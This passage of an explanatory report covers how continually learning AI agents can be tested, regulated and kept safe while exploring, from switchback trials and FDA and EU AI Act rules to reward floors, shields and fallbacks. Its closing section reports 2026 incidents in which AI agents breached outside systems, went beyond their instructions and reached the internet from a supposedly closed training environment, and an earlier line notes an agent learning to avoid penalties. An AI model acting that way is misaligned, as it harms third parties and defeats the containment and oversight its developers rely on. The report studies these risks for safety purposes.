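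*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) proves a general version of this result for markets where the effects of past conditions fade exponentially. Without a burn-in period, the error shrinks as T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the trial, so halving it takes a trial eight times as long. The exponent comes from the same trade-off as in the table. Carryover error falls as 1/l for blocks of length l, while the noise grows as √(l/T), and the two balance when l is about T^(1/3). With well-chosen burn-in periods, the error shrinks almost as T^(−1/2), which is the rate without carryover, and halving it takes a trial about four times as long.

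Engineers therefore need to know how long the effects last. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes running a series of switchback experiments to find out. The significance test in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) also depends on this duration. The test compares the observed difference with the differences that other random orders of the policies would have produced, using only results whose values under the other order are certain despite carryover. If engineers assume the effects last two hours but they last five, the test's limit on false positives is no longer guaranteed. The paper also warns that a trial with millions of rides may still contain few independent assignments, because all the rides in a block share one policy.

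*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists large carryover effects, costly switches and rapidly changing systems among the cases where a switchback design may be unsuitable. Slow drift caused by the agent belongs on this list too. If a new policy gradually drives drivers away, the shortage also affects the blocks of time that use the old policy, so the comparison misses most of the damage. If the agent learns continually on a five-hour cycle, a 30-day trial would include up to 144 versions. The result would describe the updating procedure as a whole and could not certify any single version.

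### Planned changes to medical devices

Regulators who approve a product face the same choice between judging a version and judging a procedure. Traditionally, a manufacturer of medical software in the United States needs a new authorization for each significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get specified changes authorized in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and issued the current version the following August as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

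Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of such a plan: a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The method must cover data handling, retraining, performance tests and the release procedure. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device, and the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without applying again.

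For example, the plan for software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow retraining every three months on scans from new hospitals, provided that each version detects at least 90 percent of the strokes in a test set and raises no more false alarms than the original. The plan would not cover detecting tumours as well, because that would change the device's intended use. Nor would it cover a version that failed the test or was trained by a method the plan does not describe. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also sets out when a change still requires a new application.

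The guidance allows for updates that software installs automatically, so a plan could in principle cover a continual learner. The main obstacle would be collecting evidence. If the stroke software detects about 93 percent of strokes, measuring that rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 280 confirmed strokes. A hospital network that confirms ten a day needs four weeks to collect them. If the software produced a new version every five hours, each version would therefore have to be tested on old scans, and after hundreds of versions the developers would be selecting those that happen to suit those scans. Old scans also wouldn't show whether the software had changed which patients doctors send for scanning.

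### The European rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Two of the Act's articles deal directly with learning after release.

Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. A hiring system, for example, might learn only from people it recommended, and so never get evidence that it was wrong to reject others. Having a randomly chosen group of applicants bypass the system's screening would help to reveal this agent-caused drift in the data. Because the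 duty concerns only biased outputs that return as inputs, it would hardly apply to a policy that wears out equipment, and the wording leaves unclear whether it covers a policy that makes its users easier to please.

Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change of operating system or software architecture, for example, may require one, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page. Paragraph 4 of the article makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, according to the Commission's *Article 43* page. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider defined them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The exception resembles the FDA's plans, but the article gives less detail on how to test each update.

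A July 2026 amendment postponed much of this. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the rules that contain Article 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement does not mention the part of the Act that contains Article 43, and according to the law-firm note *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that were not postponed apply from 2 August 2026. Article 43 still has little effect before the later dates, because the Act's classification of high-risk systems and the requirements to be assessed do not apply until then. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaces only paragraph 3 of Article 43, so the exception for learning systems is unchanged.

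Systems on the market before the new dates come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. The amendment does not specify whether changes made through learning count as design changes. If they do not count, a system released in November 2027 could keep learning for years without falling under Article 15.

### Do these rules reach an agent that updates every few hours?

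Neither set of rules covers most of the agents described so far. The FDA regulates medical devices, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include coding assistants or ordinary news feeds. The list does include systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour, so it could cover a dispatcher that assigned work to drivers this way. It probably would not cover a dispatcher that used only place and time, as Lyft's driver values do.

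Article 43 sets no minimum interval between updates, so frequent updates are not in themselves an obstacle for a high-risk agent. It is harder to say what counts as fixing a change in advance. A provider cannot list the weights an agent will learn next month, but it can specify which parts may change, within what limits, and which tests each version must pass. There is a good case for applying the exception to an agent whose updates stay within such limits, but a much weaker one if the agent could acquire new kinds of behaviour, as Composer did when it learned to avoid penalties.

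Frequent retraining by engineers is harder to classify. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". If a company trains a new version on live data, tests it and releases it as a fixed model, it could argue that the released system does not learn. If that argument were accepted, the company would escape the Article 15 duty on feedback loops, even though the system's outputs still shape the next version's training data. But the company would also lose the exception in Article 43 and have to judge whether each release was a substantial modification.

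CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an issue paper from a Brussels think tank, treats such retraining as a grey area. In its example, a company regularly retrains a hiring system on the latest twelve months of applications, and the system's accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. The paper notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the changes covered by the first assessment, so they have a reason to make the definition broad. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the paper's series, but its analysis on this point does not favour them. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

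Even a change that stays within an approved plan can cause harm elsewhere. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how closely to monitor them afterwards. An update covered by the plan makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. But the monitoring system was tested on the old scores, so it may now give worse warnings even though nobody has changed it. Rolling back the update would repair this fault if the monitoring system had not changed since. If it had learned from the new scores, the hospital would have to test both systems together before rolling back.

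## Exploring on a live system

Records of past cases contain no evidence about actions the old policy never took, and only outdated evidence about actions it stopped taking long ago. If one of these actions has since become the best, the agent can discover this only by trying it, usually on real customers and equipment.

### Why drift makes exploration a permanent cost

In a fixed environment, an agent needs to explore only at the start. Once it has thoroughly tested waiting for passengers at the airport and found it worse than waiting downtown, it never needs to test the airport again. In a drifting market, last year's result may no longer hold, so the agent has to keep repeating the test.

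Suppose each test loses 100 in earnings. About once a year the rejected option becomes the better one, and the agent then misses 10 a day until its next test. If it tests every τ days, it takes τ/2 days on average to notice the change, so its average daily loss is

100/τ + (1/365) × 10 × τ/2.

The daily loss is smallest when τ is about 85 days. The agent then loses about 2.3 a day, half from testing and half from discovering improvements late. If the option improved only once every four years, the best interval would double and the daily loss would halve. The loss would reach zero only if the option never improved.

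An agent can run fewer tests if it explores mainly after a change. *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that gets extra reward wherever it mispredicts the next observation or reward, which draws it towards the parts of the environment that have changed. In the paper's experiments, a standard learner failed completely when its surroundings changed in appearance, and the extra reward made it considerably more stable.

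However, an agent makes these errors only where it acts. If it has stopped sending drivers to the airport, it receives no new results from there, so an improvement causes no prediction error. Exploring after detected changes can therefore reduce the number of scheduled tests but cannot replace them.

### How live trials differ from simulated ones

It makes sense to explore in a simulator first, because mistakes there waste only computing time. But the simulator may not match the live system, so some exploration has to happen live. Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022), in *How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It*, trained an agent on one pattern of web traffic and tested it on others. Tail latency, the time within which 95 percent of requests finish, was 188 percent higher in one pattern and 38 percent higher in another than with policies trained for those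 patterns.

When an agent explores on a live system, other people bear the losses. A dispatcher that tries a poor match between driver and passenger learns something useful, but the passenger waits twenty minutes longer. Some losses are permanent, such as a crashed vehicle or a customer who never returns.

When the agent causes drift, a trial changes the returns it is meant to measure. Suppose engineers compare ten days of running with ten days of walking on the robot whose returns fall by 1 percent with each day of running. If the robot walks first, it earns 80 by walking and then 95.6 by running, a difference of 15.6. If it runs first, it still earns 95.6 by running but only 72.4 by walking, because its motors are now worn. The difference is then 23.3, so the damage from running makes running look better. In either order, the trial lowers the return from walking by about 0.8 on every later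 day.

### A floor under the reward

One protection is to limit how much reward the agent may lose by exploring. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) requires that the agent's performance never be significantly worse than that of a known baseline policy. In the usual version, the total reward up to every day t must satisfy

r₁ + … + rₜ ≥ (1 − α)(b₁ + … + bₜ),

where r is the agent's reward, b is the baseline's reward and α is the permitted loss.

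Suppose the baseline earns 100 a day and the permitted loss is 5 percent. The agent must then have earned at least 95t by the end of day t. Each day on the baseline adds 5 to its budget for exploration, and a trial that earns nothing uses up 95. After 19 days on the baseline the budget is exactly 95, so the agent may first try such an option on day 20. Its total is then 1,900, which is 95 percent of 2,000. Less risky trials can start sooner:

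| Least the trial might earn | First day it is allowed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 50 | 10 |
| 80 | 4 |
| 95 | 1 |

If the trial on day 20 earns nothing, the agent has to wait until day 40 for another like it. If it earns 120, the agent may take the same risk again on day 21.

An agent with no data on an option has to assume the worst, so these methods start slowly. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that one well-known algorithm often keeps to the baseline for a very long time before exploring. The paper points out that the agent can also consider options besides the baseline and the most promising one, since another may be safe enough to satisfy the floor and still teach the agent something.

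The floor also depends on a good estimate of what the baseline earns. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) uses a company's existing strategy as the baseline. It first assumes the company knows what that strategy earns, then extends the method to cases where it does not. In problems with states, even returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget immediately. If a trial has sent most drivers to the wrong side of the city, the baseline will earn less than usual until they return.

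A limit on total loss still allows a disastrous day. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) instead requires the expected reward in every episode to stay close to the baseline's. If each day is an episode, the agent could not commit a whole day to an option that might earn nothing. It could choose that option with 5 percent probability each day and otherwise follow the baseline, since its expected reward would still be at least 95 percent of the baseline's. But because the constraint covers only expected reward, the agent could still earn nothing on a day when it tries the option.

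### When the baseline itself decays

Suppose the baseline earns 100 on the first day and 1 less on each day after that, while the floor stays at 95 a day. The agent's budget peaks at 15 on days 5 and 6, so the rule never lets it try an option that might earn nothing. From day 12 onwards, the total falls below the floor even if the agent never explores, so the guarantee fails while the rule still prevents the agent from looking for a replacement for the baseline.

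The operator could lower the floor as the baseline's earnings fall, requiring the agent to earn 95 percent of what the baseline would have earned. But by day 50 the baseline earns only 51, so the guarantee would protect only about half the original income. The operator would also have to keep running the baseline on some cases to know what it earns, which would leave fewer cases for better policies.

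If the agent causes the decay, the floor can fail to reveal any of the loss. Suppose walking is the robot's baseline, and we estimate its return from the motors' current condition. Running always earns more than walking on the same motors, so a robot that always runs never falls below the floor, even though always walking would earn more over 100 days.

The robot should be compared with one that had walked from the start, as in policy regret. With a permitted loss of 5 percent, the floor is 7.6 a day. Running keeps the total above this floor for 58 days because the early gains build up a large surplus. By then the motors have lost 44 percent of their performance. On day 59 neither running nor walking can keep the total above the floor, so the rule detects the damage too late to prevent the loss.

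### Shields and fallbacks

A reward floor does not protect against harm that the reward doesn't measure. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) contrasts such floors with constraints on separate signals that may be unrelated to reward, such as an accident rate. Operators can use such a signal to block actions in advance or take control from the agent when danger is near.

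A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks any known to be unsafe. Hamadanian and colleagues cite a 2018 method by Dalal and colleagues that learns from logged data when an action could violate a constraint, and then blocks that action. A shield can work from the first day without any budget, but it assumes that the operator has a correct list of unsafe actions and that the list stays correct.

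Drift can make that list wrong. Suppose a warehouse robot sees obstacles 2 metres ahead and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. It needs v²/2 metres to stop from speed v, so a shield that limits its speed to 2 metres per second is just sufficient. If worn brakes halve its stopping power, the robot needs 4 metres to stop from that speed, and the shield permits collisions. A limit of 1.4 metres per second would be safe. The operator has to test the brakes regularly, especially if the agent has learned to brake hard, which wears them out faster.

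A fallback lets the agent act freely until the system approaches a dangerous state, and then hands control to a trusted policy. This allows more exploration than a shield, but it works only if a monitor detects the danger in time and the trusted policy can still restore safety.

In the server system that Hamadanian and colleagues studied, the agent can send a copy of a slow request to another server, which may answer sooner but adds to the load. If any server's queue grows beyond 50 requests, a fallback policy takes over and stops all copying. The agent regains control only when every queue is below 3 requests. The wide gap between these thresholds keeps control from switching back and forth between the agent and the fallback.

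Suppose the servers can process 100 requests a second, 95 arrive, and the agent adds 20 copies. The backlog grows by 15 requests a second. Once the fallback stops the copying, the backlog shrinks by 5 a second and the system recovers. But if traffic rises to 110 requests a second, the backlog still grows by 10 a second without any copies, so the fallback can activate as designed and still not make the system safe.

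### A framework for live learning from 2022

Hamadanian and colleagues combined the fallback with a detector that recognizes which kind of workload is active. The agent explores once when it meets a new kind, and it keeps a separate policy for each kind so that learning a new one does not overwrite the others. The researchers also tried exploring a little all the time, but this produced poor policies and was hard to tune.

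The main test used a simulated group of ten servers and one day of traffic recorded at a large web company. One job in ten took ten times as long as normal. Every half second, the agent chose how long to wait before copying a slow request, from 3 to 300 milliseconds, or not to copy slow requests at all.

On a workload that changed slowly, the framework did 22 percent better on average than a single learner, and up to twice as well. When workloads alternated very quickly, a single network that received information about the current workload did just as well as separate policies, because each round of training included all the workloads. A detector error rate of 10 percent did no noticeable harm.

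Another approach tested was to train one network on stored experience. A small store lost the data on old workloads, while in a large one the old data crowded out data on a new workload. More elaborate ways of storing data helped in some schedules and failed in others.

In a second system, the agent chose the quality of streamed video for five groups of users with different connections. It started with decisions where a mistake could do little harm and gradually took over riskier ones. With separate policies, it nearly matched agents trained for each group and did better than a standard rule that doesn't learn, but with a single policy it did not beat that rule.

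The framework explores each kind of workload only once, which assumes that the best action for a known workload never changes. If the company installed faster servers, copying requests sooner might become the best choice, but a detector that tracks only traffic would not register the change. The researchers also state that training cannot affect the drift in their problem. Their results therefore support the framework for external drift, but not for an agent whose exploration drives its users away.

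### Remembering safety rules after a change

In 2026 Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested whether learners keep to a safety rule when their circumstances change. They define the problem as earning the most reward on the current task under two conditions:

1. On every earlier task, the policy's expected reward must stay within ε of the best it had reached there.
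2. On every task so far, including the current one, each expected safety cost must stay below its limit.

In one of their three simulations, a two-legged running robot earns reward for speed but must stay below about 3.2 metres per second. After every million steps, it loses a leg or gets one back. The researchers compared an ordinary learner (PPO) with methods designed for safety, memory or both. They measured forgetting as the drop in reward when the robot returned to an earlier condition, as a share of what it had learned there.

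| Method | Designed for | Reward | Forgetting | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Neither | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| PPO with EWC | Memory | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 |
| CPO | Safety | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| Safe EWC | Both | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |

EWC, or elastic weight consolidation, protects old skills by adding a penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after an earlier task, Fᵢ measures how much that weight mattered for that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps important weights close to their earlier values while letting the others change to fit new tasks.

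Safe EWC, the researchers' own method, also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. Ignoring a small penalty for effort, the robot gets about 3.2 per step at the speed limit and 3.5 − 5 = −1.5 at 3.5 metres per second, so it has no reason to speed. The result in the table is promising but uncertain, because there were only five runs and Safe EWC's safety cost varied between them by more than its average.

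The results were more worrying for a robot arm that had to close a faucet, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. CPO's violations jumped when the task changed from the faucet to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same, and jumped again when the button task came back. Safe EWC avoided these jumps but completed only 14 percent of its tasks, compared with 85 percent for CPO. Safe EWC receives a penalty of 450 for each step the mug lies on its side, which may have taught the arm to avoid the mug by doing very little.

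Coursey and colleagues also tried protecting only the weights that had produced safe behaviour. Training could still change the weights behind the robot's violations, but this alone did not teach it to act safely, and its safety cost on the running task hardly improved, at 6,294.

These experiments are easier than deployment because the agent knows when each change happens. The safety limits also apply only on average, so an agent can satisfy them and still cause an accident. The researchers leave rules that an agent must never break as an open problem. For an operator, the most useful finding is that the period just after a change is especially risky, which is also when the agent most needs to explore.

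### Trials on people

A company can accept a loss itself but needs a better justification for imposing one on its customers or workers. Asking for consent is reasonable when a trial could seriously affect someone's health, income or beliefs, but probably excessive when the trial might only make a video slightly blurrier. Consent is harder to obtain for a continual learner because it chooses its trials as it goes, so the company cannot describe each one in advance. The company can still tell people what kinds of action the agent may try, what limits apply and how to opt out.

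Consent offers only limited protection. In a ride-hailing trial, a rider who agrees to take part cannot consent for another rider who loses a driver because of it. People who volunteer may also differ from those who refuse, so a policy that works for volunteers may fail for everyone else.

A reward floor does not ensure that the burden is shared fairly. If 100 drivers normally earn 100 a day each, a floor of 95 percent on their combined income would allow the same five drivers to earn nothing every day. A limit on each driver's loss would prevent this. The company could also bear the loss itself by making up any drop in a driver's earnings during a trial. However, drivers with guaranteed pay may turn down more trips, and the trial would then no longer measure how they normally behave.

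Trials can burden small groups more even if the agent treats every group alike. Suppose it needs 100 trials to learn which policy suits a district. Those trials would affect 1 percent of a month's trips in a district with 10,000 trips a month, but 20 percent in a district with 500. Banning trials in small districts would leave their residents with a policy that suits other people. Spreading the trials over a longer period would lower the monthly burden but slow improvement.

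Some effects of a trial continue after it ends. If a chatbot tries out a more encouraging tone and a user gives up a prescribed medicine as a result, restoring the old tone does not undo the harm. Trials that could change people's preferences are even harder to judge, because users may approve afterwards only because the trial has changed what they want. It is therefore safer to have experts review high-stakes replies before any user sees them, and to keep following up with the people in a trial after it ends.

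### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 some AI companies paused training after their agents acted on other people's systems. Most of these agents were in testing or training, where developers expect mistakes but also expect to contain them.

In July, OpenAI's models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, OpenAI halted development after the breach and again in late September, hours after disclosing that agents searching government websites had gone beyond their instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* links the September halt to a different incident, in which an agent in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed. Nolan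 (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic also temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorized actions.

By late October, OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models, according to Business Standard. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that these models may no longer use the internet during training, a rule OpenAI intends to keep until it has adequate safeguards. After the July breach, the company had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging, but its own tests then found weaknesses in almost all the services behind them. Shields face the same difficulty, because blocking the known routes does not protect against the unknown ones.

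Anthropic has since delayed other work as a precaution. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reported on 30 November that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic must also wait 14 days before using new frontier models to develop their successors, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90. On 2 December, Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reported that the pretraining delay could last beyond January if the safeguards were not ready.

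Training without internet access protects outsiders while the model is learning, but it makes training more like simulation. A model trained this way may first use the real internet after its release, so its developers will have less evidence of how it behaves there.
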